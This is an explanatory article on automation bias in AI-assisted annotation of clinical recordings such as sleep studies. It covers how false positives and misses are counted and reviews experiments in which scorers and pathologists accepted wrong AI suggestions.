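# Automation bias in AI-assisted clinical event annotation: how trust in model suggestions changes human false positives and misses

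## Marking events in medical recordings and counting the errors

Event annotation means going through a long recording and marking each place where a given kind of event appears. In medicine, the recording may be a night of sleep, a day of brain activity or a video of the bowel, and the events may be brief awakenings, seizures or lesions. Clinicians and technicians have traditionally found these events by eye. Increasingly, an AI model also processes the recording and suggests events, which the annotator can accept, change, reject or ignore.

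Model suggestions change the errors that people make. An annotator who sees them may catch events they would otherwise miss, but may also accept marks that are wrong. One concern is automation bias, roughly the habit of giving an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, more weight than it deserves. Studying these effects requires counting errors, which takes more decisions than one might expect when the recording is continuous.

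### A night of sleep

Polysomnography is an overnight test that records brain waves, breathing, blood oxygen, and eye and leg movements at the same time. Among other events, scorers look for arousals, which are short shifts toward wakefulness. The rules of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) define an arousal as an abrupt change in the frequency of the electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical signal from the scalp, that lasts at least 3 seconds and follows at least 10 seconds of sleep. In REM sleep, chin muscle tone must also rise. Healthy sleepers have arousals too, but frequent ones break up sleep and point to disorders such as obstructive sleep apnea, in which the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes.

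Scorers usually mark only the onset of an arousal. Some research suggests that its duration matters clinically, but it isn't used in routine practice. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024), in *ALPEC*, published 113 recordings from a German hospital's sleep laboratory. Almost every arousal in them was marked as exactly three seconds long, the annotation software's default, so only the start times carried information.

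The marks are mainly used to calculate the arousal index, the number of arousals per hour of sleep. They also affect the apnea-hypopnea index, which is used to grade the severity of sleep apnea. A hypopnea is a partial drop in airflow. The AASM's *Polysomnography for obstructive sleep apnea should include arousal based scoring* recommends counting a hypopnea that occurs with an arousal, even if the patient's oxygen level does not fall significantly. Missing an arousal can therefore also remove a breathing event from the total.

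Marking events in medical recordings is slow and needs experts. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2025), watched seven intensive-care clinicians mark on printed charts the periods when patients were coming off a ventilator. The clinicians often read through an entire admission and back again before marking anything, then rechecked the data and adjusted their marks. AI suggestions could shorten this search, but clinicians who rely on them may also search less thoroughly.

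### Deciding whether a mark is correct

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, a set of marks they treat as correct. They also need a time tolerance, because two people rarely mark an event at exactly the same instant. Kraft and colleagues' ALPEC framework for grading arousal detectors allows 15 seconds on either side of a reference event. Scorers normally view a recording in 30-second pages, and the exact timing has little clinical importance.

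Suppose the reference standard has an arousal at 1:12:40 a.m., and a mark must fall within 15 seconds of it to match. A mark at 1:12:48 is a true positive. A mark at 1:20:00, with no reference event nearby, is a false positive. If the scorer puts no mark within 15 seconds of the arousal, the arousal is a miss, or false negative.

Scoring needs a further rule when events are close together. If one suggestion covers two arousals, ALPEC counts one as detected and the other as missed. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on EEG analysis, is more lenient with seizures. One predicted event may detect several reference events, and several predictions around the same seizure add no false positives. The same marks can therefore produce different error counts. In *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) review software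 that finds epileptic spikes in the EEG. They want researchers to set the matching rule in advance, and note that no single tolerance suits every setting.

A dummy detector in Kraft and colleagues' 2024 tests shows most clearly how much the scoring rule matters. It predicted an arousal in every 30-second window of the night. It was counted as finding every arousal when graded window by window, but none under ALPEC, which rejects any single predicted interval longer than 60 seconds.

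### Why nobody counts the true negatives

Medical tests are usually reported with a specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. Each of those people is a true negative. A sleep recording has no comparable list of non-events, because there is no good way to count the arousals that did not happen in a given hour. *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for validating seizure detectors, leaves specificity out of event scoring because non-seizure events are "ill-defined".

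Specificity and accuracy can be calculated by cutting the night into seconds and grading each one, but the results are nearly useless when events are rare. *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 50 nights, or about 1.38 million seconds, of which a majority of the human scorers marked about 47,000 as arousal. Half of the seconds the detector flagged were wrong, yet its specificity was 0.97. Its accuracy, the share of all seconds labelled correctly, works out at about 97 percent, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about the same.

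Event scoring therefore relies on two measures that need no true negatives. Writing TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of marks that are correct. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of reference events that have a mark. Marking more freely tends to raise recall and lower precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single score:

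F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall. F2 equals 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so each miss adds four to the denominator and each false positive adds one.

In an invented example, a night has five hours of sleep and 100 arousals in the reference standard. Scorer A makes 80 marks, 60 of them correct. Scorer B makes 140 marks, 80 of them correct.

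| | Correct marks | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Scorer B | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

B found 20 more arousals than A but also marked 40 more false positives. Their F1 scores are equal, and B's F2 score is clearly higher. However, B's arousal index is less accurate than A's. The reference value is 20 per hour, while A's marks give 16 and B's give 28. A third scorer with 40 misses and 40 false positives would get exactly 20, because the index depends only on the total number of marks, so misses and false positives cancel.

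### Experts disagree about what is there

All of these numbers depend on the reference standard being correct, which is doubtful for arousals because experts often disagree about them. In the study by Pitkänen and colleagues, ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centers independently marked arousals in the same 50 nights of recordings. Over the whole set, one scorer marked 2,737 arousals and another marked 8,679. Together they marked 15,304 separate places, and at least five of the ten agreed on only 5,111 of them. When one scorer's marks served as the reference for another's, the median F1 was 0.57. An F1 near that value is therefore weak evidence that a scorer was careless.

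Agreement can be much better than this. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compared three scorers who each had at least ten years' experience and had reviewed the scoring manual together beforehand. Their agreement on arousals, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.869, and it fell to 0.823 for patients with severe apnea. The study compared scores by 30-second stretch, which is more forgiving than matching individual events, so 0.869 is not directly comparable with 0.57. Still, the shared preparation probably accounts for some of the gap.

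Experts also disagree when they annotate recordings other than sleep studies. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites a kappa of only 0.38 among EEG experts who looked for periodic discharges, a repeating abnormal pattern, in intensive-care recordings. The paper describes the ground truth as "shifting" because it depends on which experts supply it.

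A false positive is a mark that is not in the reference standard, even though an event may well have occurred there. If the reference standard requires agreement from at least five of ten experts, a place that only four marked counts as a false positive for all four.

The choice of reference matters even more when scorers use AI. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on AI suggestions in arousal scoring, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. They compared eight professional scorers against two reference standards. One was the hospital laboratory's routine annotation, made by a single expert per recording. The other was a statistical consensus of the laboratory's marks and the participants' unaided marks. The AI was trained on the laboratory's annotations, so it probably reproduced some of that laboratory's habits. A scorer who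 follows such a model will move closer to the laboratory's marks even if their judgment has not improved.

### From confidence to suggestions

A detector of this kind computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for whether an arousal is beginning at each moment of the night. The software shows a suggestion wherever the score exceeds a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more suggestions, with fewer misses and more false positives.

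Kraft and colleagues (2024) tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the training recordings and kept the one with the highest average F2. They wanted the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, because human reviewers can deal with false positives efficiently but must search the night's recording again to find a missed arousal.

The 2025 experiment used a detector with this tuning, and Kraft and colleagues list its results for 14 whole nights. On one night the detector found 198 arousals, missed 11 and produced 133 false positives, so a reader would have had to reject two in every five suggestions. On another night, with the same threshold, it found 98 arousals, missed 51 and produced only 30 false positives. Tuning for high average recall does not guarantee high recall for a particular patient, and a reader cannot easily tell which kind of night they are reviewing. The tuning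 also depends on readers rejecting the false positives, which no threshold can ensure.

The appropriate threshold also depends on the setting. Ma and colleagues point out that the useful measure may be false candidates per recording for a 20-minute EEG, but false alarms per patient per day in intensive care, because staff tire of alarms.

### Three ways to use the suggestions

With AI-first assistance, the annotator works through the recording with the model's suggestions on screen from the start, so there is no record of what the same person would have marked alone.

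Second-pass assistance provides that record. The annotator first marks the whole recording unaided, then reviews it with the suggestions visible and revises the marks. This takes more work, but researchers can compare the two versions to see which marks the annotator added or removed after seeing the suggestions. Kraft and colleagues tested both arrangements in 2025 and called the second-pass arrangement quality control. In their software, the final scoring contained the scorer's own marks and any suggestions the scorer had accepted, so a scorer could reject a suggestion by leaving it alone.

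In highlighted-only review, the annotator checks only the software's suggestions, which can save a great deal of time. Ma and colleagues describe a test on 100 portable EEG recordings, averaging 20.6 hours each, in which an expert looked only at the two-second stretches that the software had flagged as possible epileptic discharges. The review took an average of 2.4 minutes per recording, and the expert identified 39 of the 42 recordings that contained discharges. The expert only had to decide whether each recording contained any discharges, and a few good examples among the flagged stretches can be enough for that. An arousal index requires a full count, so every arousal that the software fails to highlight makes the count too low.

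## What automation bias is and how it differs from justified trust

Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, flight computers were planning routes and detecting faults that pilots had once found by reading the instruments, so a pilot could wait for a message instead. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who worked with NASA, tested pilots in such cockpits and published the results in 1998. They used the term "automation bias" for errors that result when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For a pilot, this means using the message as a shortcut and no longer looking at the evidence behind it.

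Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not report it.

### An experiment with perfect gauges

People also miss things without automation, so an omission error is hard to identify from a single case. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that dealt with this by giving two groups the same events. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond, while the other half had only the instruments.

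The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3 percent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

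Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, presented these figures as a warning about cockpit design. It did not mention that the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. The aid was worth having, but it caused errors that the students could have avoided by looking at a gauge.

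Aviation Today also describes a simulator trial with professional pilots, who might be less careless than students. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking clinicians whether they trust an AI too much may therefore reveal little about how they use its suggestions.

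### The same errors in annotation

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed research on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians. They defined automation bias more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Most of the studies they reviewed found that the software improved overall performance, but they warned that this research often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

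In event annotation, a wrong suggestion that the annotator accepts becomes a false positive. An event that the AI passed over may become a miss. The full set of possibilities is a little larger:

| AI and annotator | Event in the reference standard | No event there |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, accepted | Correct mark | False positive: commission error |
| Suggestion, rejected | Miss, despite correct advice | Correct rejection |
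| No suggestion, annotator marks | Correct mark | False positive of the annotator's own |
| No suggestion, no mark | Miss: possibly an omission error | Nothing to count |

The last row includes "possibly" because an annotator working alone might have missed the same event. A commission error is easier to spot because the file contains the accepted suggestion, but the annotator might have made the same wrong mark unaided.

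### Acting on suggestions and resting on silence

Both kinds of error come from habits that are often useful. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use "compliance" for the tendency to act when an alarm or similar cue gives a signal, and "reliance" for the tendency to hold back when it gives none. An annotator complies by accepting suggestions and relies by passing over stretches without any.

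Compliance makes sense when most suggestions are correct, and reliance makes sense when the stretches without suggestions seldom contain an event. A detector can meet one condition without the other, as two contrasting nights from Kraft and colleagues' arousal detector show. On one night, only 60 percent of the suggestions were correct, but the detector missed few arousals. On the other, 77 percent of the 128 suggestions were correct, but the detector missed 51 arousals, a third of the total. A scorer had more reason to accept suggestions on the second night, but less reason to trust the stretches without them.

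Spot checks may not help the scorer tell such nights apart. Suppose the night with 51 missed arousals lasted seven hours, or 840 pages of 30 seconds, and each suggestion and each missed arousal fell on its own page. The detector would leave 712 pages blank, and 93 percent of those would contain no arousal. A scorer who checked a handful of blank pages could easily find no arousals and conclude that the rest were safe to skip.

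Compliance and reliance are probably distinct but connected habits. If they were fully separate, an aid's false alarms would reduce only compliance and its misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses did reduce only reliance, but that false alarms reduced both. In other experiments, misses also had some effect on compliance.

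For annotation, this suggests that low decision thresholds have a drawback the F2 score doesn't measure, because a reader who has rejected dozens of false positives may start rejecting correct suggestions too. However, these findings come from monitoring tasks in which people often had other work at the same time. An annotator can usually stop and examine each suggestion, so the effect may be weaker.

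### Other causes of the same errors

Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes it as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are very reliable. A complacent scorer does not open the page, but automation bias can also affect a scorer who opens it, sees an unconvincing EEG and accepts the suggestion anyway. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap because attention plays a central part in both. Skitka's results fit with that, since students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

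Anchoring is the pull of a first piece of information on a later judgment. A machine's suggestion can cause it, but so can a colleague's guess or even an irrelevant number. In annotation, a person might mark an event's onset a few seconds closer to the AI's mark than they otherwise would. With a tolerance of 15 seconds, most such shifts would not count as errors.

Suggestions may also make a scorer more willing to mark events in general. A scorer who sees the AI propose many doubtful arousals may conclude that the laboratory wants doubtful ones marked, and start marking them everywhere. The location of the extra false positives helps distinguish this from commission errors. If 18 of 20 fall on wrong suggestions, the scorer was probably following the AI, but if they are scattered over the night, the scorer has more likely lowered their own standard for marking an arousal.

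Writing about alerting systems in 2009, Alberdi and colleagues object to the term "over-reliance". They think it encourages a mistaken view of why people err with computer support, and so leads to remedies, such as training, that address only some of the causes. This is a fair warning against inferring a mental state from an error count. The term is still useful for describing a pattern of decisions if one has shown that the trust was excessive.

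### Why agreement with the AI is weak evidence

A scorer's marks can match the AI's suggestions 90 percent of the time without automation bias. The bias is present only if the suggestions changed the marks, the changes made them worse, and the scorer had enough evidence to know better.

The scorer and the detector can agree often even if the suggestions changed nothing, because both work from the same recording and both will mark an obvious arousal. With AI-first assistance there are no unaided marks to compare, so nobody can say how much of the 90 percent agreement is due to influence.

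Where the suggestions did change the marks, they may have improved them. For example, a tired scorer overlooks an arousal at 4 a.m., the software flags it, and the scorer looks again and sees it plainly in the EEG. Such corrections raise the agreement figure, and they are the reason for using the software.

A change for the worse may also have been reasonable. If nine in ten suggestions of some kind are correct and the scorer can't tell which, accepting all of them is the best policy when misses and false positives matter equally. One in ten will be a false positive, but more care would not have prevented it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own view first and check any disagreement, with uncalibrated reliance, in which they settle disagreement by deferring. This is a sensible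 description of good practice, but it doesn't quite work as a test for bias, because a clinician who has checked and remains unsure may be right to defer to a more accurate system.

Low agreement with the model does not rule out automation bias. A scorer may think carefully about the suggestions and reject half of them, yet never check the parts of the recording where the model suggested nothing.

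Better evidence comes from having the same reader, or comparable readers, judge cases where the AI is wrong, both with and without its output. If they make more errors with the output, it caused the additional errors. Radiology researchers have planted wrong AI findings to measure this effect. To call the effect bias, researchers must also show that the readers had evidence that should have outweighed the advice. Skitka's students had such evidence because they knew that the gauges were always right. A sleep recording offers nothing so conclusive, and the nearest equivalent is probably a false suggestion at a place that the same readers consistently leave unmarked when working alone.

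### Measuring it in pathology

An experiment with pathologists comes fairly close to this test, though its task was estimation, not event annotation. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a real model that detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the others.

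The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the reference value, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumor cells. They then looked for cases in which an expert's estimate fell on the opposite side of 25 percent from the AI's when the expert worked alone, but on the same side in the second round.

There were 67 such reversals among the 560 assisted estimates. In 29 of them, the expert switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and in the other 38, from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Those 38 make up about 7 percent of the 560 estimates, which is the automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. They note that it falls within the 6 to 11 percent that Goddard and colleagues had found in other medical fields.

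The 560 estimates behind the 7 percent include those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start, and neither could produce a harmful reversal. The rate must be higher among the remaining estimates. However, the experiment had no group that made the second estimate without AI. Experts who judge the same image twice will sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25 percent, especially when the true value is close to it, so some of the 38 reversals (and some of the 29) would probably have happened without any advice.

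Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, but the experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points. Both results are possible because a change counts as a reversal only if it crosses the threshold, regardless of its size. An expert who goes from 60 to 45 percent on an image with 46 percent tumor cells becomes much more accurate without crossing the threshold, while a drop from 27 to 24 percent counts as a reversal.

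Half of the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown. The number of harmful reversals was the same with the countdown as without it, 19 out of 280. The estimates in those reversals were further from the truth under time pressure, by 27.79 points against 19.42, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste made the bias more severe. With 19 cases on each side and standard deviations of 21 and 17 points, that difference could easily be chance. Their evidence that haste increased the AI's influence in general is firmer. They measured influence with a variant of the "weight of advice", which in its basic form is:

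Weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI estimate − own estimate)

If an expert first estimates 30 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 10 percent and settles on 20 percent, the weight is 0.5. The average weight across participants was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Rosbach and colleagues describe this movement as anchoring. But they acknowledge that a weight of about 0.5 is also reasonable when combining two independent estimates of similar quality, and people usually give advice from others only about 0.3. We therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether the experts were biased. Better evidence of bias is that they still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they seem to have recognized some of the bad advice without discounting it fully. More experienced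 participants gave the AI less weight overall, which would have reduced the effect of both its errors and its corrections.

### Two hard cases

A scorer can get more accurate results by accepting every suggestion from an AI that is better than they are. In a hypothetical night with 100 arousals, the scorer alone would find 60 and add 20 false positives, while the AI finds 85 and adds 25. By accepting every suggestion and marking nothing else, the scorer raises their F1 from 0.67 to 0.81.

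Whether this is automation bias depends on what the scorer could have seen. If the 25 false suggestions look just like real arousals, and the scorer has good reason to think the AI is the better judge, accepting them is justified trust. If ten of them are movement artifacts that the scorer would recognize at a glance, accepting those ten is a commission error, even though the night as a whole was scored better than the scorer would have managed alone. Likewise, missing any of the 15 undetected arousals that the scorer would have found alone is an omission error. The scorer's results should be compared with what they could have achieved by using the AI and also checking the recording themselves. Skitka's aided students were in a similar position. They could have used the gauges to correct the aid's errors, but their average score was almost exactly the 88 correct responses out of 100 they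 would have got by obeying the aid on every event.

The scorer's reasons for trusting the AI also matter. A scorer who accepts every suggestion without knowing how accurate the AI is may get the same good result, but would have accepted a bad detector's suggestions just as readily and got a bad result.

Automation bias is harder to distinguish from justified trust when experts disagree about whether an arousal occurred, as Pitkänen and colleagues' ten scorers often did. Suppose the AI suggests an arousal that four of the ten would mark, and a scorer who would not have marked it alone accepts the suggestion. The mark counts as a false positive against a majority reference standard, but it is hard to call it an error of judgment when four experienced scorers would have made it without AI.

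A pattern of such marks might settle the matter, though a single one can't. If the scorer accepts most disputed events that carry a suggestion but marks few comparable events without one, the AI's suggestions are determining how the doubtful cases are scored. That may be acceptable if the scorer's job is to follow a particular laboratory's conventions and the AI was trained on that laboratory's marks, since its suggestions are then evidence of what the laboratory would count. It is harder to defend when the scorer is supposed to give a second opinion, because the accepted suggestions enter the patient's arousal index under the scorer's name, and a later reader will mistake them for independent agreement.

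## The sleep-arousal experiment: fewer misses and more false positives

Kraft and colleagues tuned their arousal detector to miss as few arousals as possible, assuming that human scorers could deal efficiently with the extra false positives. In 2025 they showed the detector's suggestions to eight professional scorers, who had first marked the same recordings alone. With the suggestions, the scorers missed half as many arousals, but they also accepted many suggestions that were wrong according to the experts' consensus.

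### Eight scorers, two recordings, two passes

The detector is a neural network that processes all of a night's signals together. Kraft and colleagues developed it on 93 recordings from the hospital in Esslingen, Germany. When they tested it on 14 others, its average precision was 0.59 and its average recall was 0.81. In the experiment the decision threshold was only 0.11, so the detector made suggestions even at low confidence scores.

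All eight scorers had worked in sleep diagnostics for at least four years, and more than half for over ten. Many experts had declined to take part, mostly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or make their expertise public. The eight who agreed were probably more open to AI than their colleagues.

Each scorer worked remotely while a moderator watched the shared screen. After training on one patient, scorers scored four more in random order, each from the start of the recording until 1 a.m., or about three hours of sleep per patient. They had AI-first assistance for two of these patients and second-pass assistance for the other two, with explanations for only one of the second-pass patients. The error counts come from the two second-pass patients, because only they have marks from both before and after scorers saw the AI's suggestions. Those two recordings included about six hours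 of sleep in total, for which the AI made 210 suggestions.

Kraft and colleagues chose patients on whom the detector did well, so that the scorers could benefit from it. On the training patient, the detector found 95 percent of the laboratory's arousals, and 77 percent of its suggestions were correct, the best overall result among the 14 test recordings. They did not use two other recordings because more than half of the detector's suggestions were wrong. The error counts might therefore be worse on ordinary recordings.

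### Building a consensus from nine sets of marks

Kraft and colleagues built the consensus from nine sets of unaided marks: those of the eight scorers and the hospital laboratory's own. A program first grouped marks that lay within about ten seconds of each other and discarded any mark that no other annotator shared. A statistical procedure then estimated which groups were real arousals and how reliable each annotator was, using each estimate to improve the other. For each group it calculated:

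Odds of a real arousal = prior odds × s / (1 − p) for each annotator who marked it × (1 − s) / p for each annotator who did not

Here s is an annotator's sensitivity and p is their specificity, the share of false groups they leave unmarked. Specificity is well defined here because the groups form a finite list of candidates. The procedure starts with both values at 0.99 for everyone, calculates the odds for every group, re-estimates s and p from the result, and repeats until the values settle.

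The formula gives less weight to people who mark arousals freely. For example, a mark from a hypothetical annotator with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 multiplies the odds of an arousal by four. If the specificity is only 0.3 and the sensitivity is unchanged, the mark multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

The 76 groups with a probability of at least one half became the consensus arousals. The annotators had disagreed widely about them, with an average kappa between pairs of 0.12, barely above chance. That figure somewhat understates their agreement, because it covers only places that at least two people marked and excludes the long quiet stretches that everyone left blank. The ten scorers in the study by Pitkänen and colleagues also agreed only weakly.

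### Half the misses, but many more false positives

The table gives each scorer's counts against the consensus, first alone and then after the second pass. Kraft and colleagues call the scorers HU-1 to HU-8.

| | Correct marks | False positives | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-1 | 62 → 64 | 40 → 69 | 14 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| HU-2 | 40 → 45 | 59 → 78 | 36 → 31 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| HU-3 | 65 → 67 | 59 → 73 | 11 → 9 | 0.65 → 0.62 |
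| HU-4 | 47 → 59 | 29 → 53 | 29 → 17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| HU-5 | 56 → 75 | 156 → 236 | 20 → 1 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| HU-6 | 41 → 67 | 54 → 95 | 35 → 9 | 0.48 → 0.56 |
| HU-7 | 61 → 66 | 41 → 53 | 15 → 10 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| HU-8 | 35 → 65 | 13 → 67 | 41 → 11 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| All eight | 407 → 508 | 451 → 724 | 201 → 100 | mean 0.57 → 0.57 |
| AI alone | 73 | 137 | 3 | 0.51 |

All eight people missed fewer arousals and made more false positives. Average recall rose from 0.67 to 0.84, while average precision fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Mean F1 changed by 0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.037. With so few people, a small gain or loss in F1 could easily have gone undetected.

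Kraft and colleagues publish slightly different averages for unaided scoring because they count the laboratory's marks as a ninth annotator. That annotator never used the AI and had 94 false positives when judged against the consensus. Including it raises the unaided average from 56 false positives to 61, which makes the increase to 90 after the second pass look smaller than it was.

The scorers added many marks and deleted almost none. For the patient whose suggestions came without explanations, only one scorer deleted anything, and for the other patient, half the scorers deleted nothing. The total number of marks grew from 858 to 1,232. Of the 374 net additions, 101 (27 percent) were correct according to the consensus and 273 were false positives.

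The added marks varied widely in number and accuracy among scorers. HU-8 made the fewest marks alone, 48, and finished with 132; 30 of the 84 additions were correct. HU-1 had the highest unaided F1 and the largest drop, adding 31 marks, of which two were correct. The three strongest unaided scorers, HU-1, HU-3 and HU-7, together recovered nine of their 40 misses and added 55 false positives. Their high unaided scores call for some caution because the consensus procedure also rated these three as the most reliable, so their own marks strongly influenced what counted as correct.

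No scorer went through a recording twice without the AI, so the counts can't show what a second look alone would have changed. Scorers may well find more arousals when they reread a recording. But they should also delete some marks, and these scorers deleted very few, which fits better with an effect of the AI's suggestions.

*World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) isolates that effect in a related experiment by planting wrong suggestions. Sixteen sleep technologists assigned a sleep stage to each 30-second page of an hour's recording, with and without suggestions, at least a week apart. When suggestions were on, half of the pages had one, and the researchers made a fifth of those suggestions wrong. Correct suggestions raised the technologists' accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, with no significant difference between suggestions presented as an AI's and those presented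 as a human's. The experiment can't measure missed events, because every page gets a label in sleep staging. But it makes it more likely that wrong suggestions caused many of the false positives in the arousal experiment.

### Could the scorers tell right suggestions from wrong ones?

Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The 27 percent figure alone doesn't establish this. Most of the suggestions a scorer could have added were wrong, so even a fairly discerning scorer might have added more wrong ones than right ones. Comparing the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect suggestions is more informative.

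The published results don't include acceptance rates, but we can estimate them roughly from the counts if we assume that every added mark was an accepted suggestion and ignore the few deletions.

The scorers accepted between 50 and 57 percent of the correct suggestions that were new to them. The eight scorers had 201 misses between them across the 76 consensus arousals, and they gained 101 correct marks. The percentage is a range because the AI had also missed three of the 76 arousals. If all eight scorers had found those three, the AI offered a correction for all 201 misses. If all eight had missed them, 24 of the misses had no suggestion, which leaves 177.

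The AI showed each of the eight scorers the same 137 wrong suggestions, or 1,096 in all. If none of these matched a mistake the scorer had already made alone, the 273 added false positives amount to an acceptance rate of 25 percent. If some did match, fewer suggestions were new and the rate is higher. For seven of the scorers, all 295 unaided false positives could have matched wrong suggestions. HU-5 added 80 false positives in the second pass, and so can have marked at most 57 of the 137 beforehand. The overlap is therefore at most 352, which would leave 744 new wrong suggestions, of which the scorers accepted 37 percent.

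| | New to the scorers | Accepted | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 177 to 201 | 101 | 50 to 57 percent |
| Wrong suggestions | 744 to 1,096 | 273 | 25 to 37 percent |

On this estimate, the scorers accepted correct suggestions about 1.4 to 2.3 times as often as wrong ones. Of the marks they added, 27 percent were correct, compared with the 14 to 21 percent expected if they had accepted suggestions at random. They could therefore tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to filter this detector's output. The scorers rejected most of the wrong suggestions, but most of the suggestions they accepted were still wrong, because there were roughly four to six wrong suggestions for every correct one that was new to a scorer.

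The result holds without HU-5, the most unusual scorer. By the same calculation, the other seven accepted 45 to 51 percent of the correct suggestions and 20 to 29 percent of the wrong ones, though they differed among themselves. HU-7 accepted at least a third of the correct suggestions and at most an eighth of the wrong ones. HU-1 accepted wrong suggestions slightly more often than correct ones, but this may well be chance, because HU-1 had only 11 to 14 new correct suggestions to accept.

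The absence of a suggestion would have been more useful to the scorers than the suggestions themselves. The detector missed only three consensus arousals, so a scorer could have had at most three correct marks in places without a suggestion. By the estimate above, HU-5 had at least 99 false positives in such places after scoring alone. Deleting every mark without a matching suggestion would have removed all of these and no more than three correct marks. Instead, HU-5's false positives went up by 80. The scorers had no way to know how informative a missing suggestion was, and nothing in their instructions suggested using it this way. Deleting a mark also required them to reconsider a decision they had already made, while accepting a new suggestion did not.

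When asked afterwards about the low threshold, four of the eight scorers wanted it higher, three found it appropriate and one wanted it lower. One of the four who wanted it higher would have preferred to add a few missed arousals by hand rather than delete many wrong ones.

### The same marks under the laboratory's standard

Kraft and colleagues also graded the marks against the hospital laboratory's routine annotation. In the same six hours, the laboratory marked 160 arousals, more than twice as many as the consensus. Only 66 of its marks matched a consensus arousal.

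| | Experts' consensus | Laboratory's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the reference standard | 76 | 160 |
| AI suggestions that were correct, of 210 | 73 | 130 |
| Net added marks that were correct, of 374 | 101 | 239 |
| Mean precision, alone → with AI | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Mean recall, alone → with AI | 0.67 → 0.84 | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| Mean F1, alone → with AI | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.56 |

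By this standard, the second pass was a clear success. All eight scorers improved their F1, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The test reverses the signs of the scorers' changes in all 256 possible combinations and counts how many give an average change at least as large as the real one. When all eight scorers improve, p is close to the lowest value possible for a group of this size. The scorers also became more alike, with the standard deviation of their F1 scores falling from 0.09 to 0.05.

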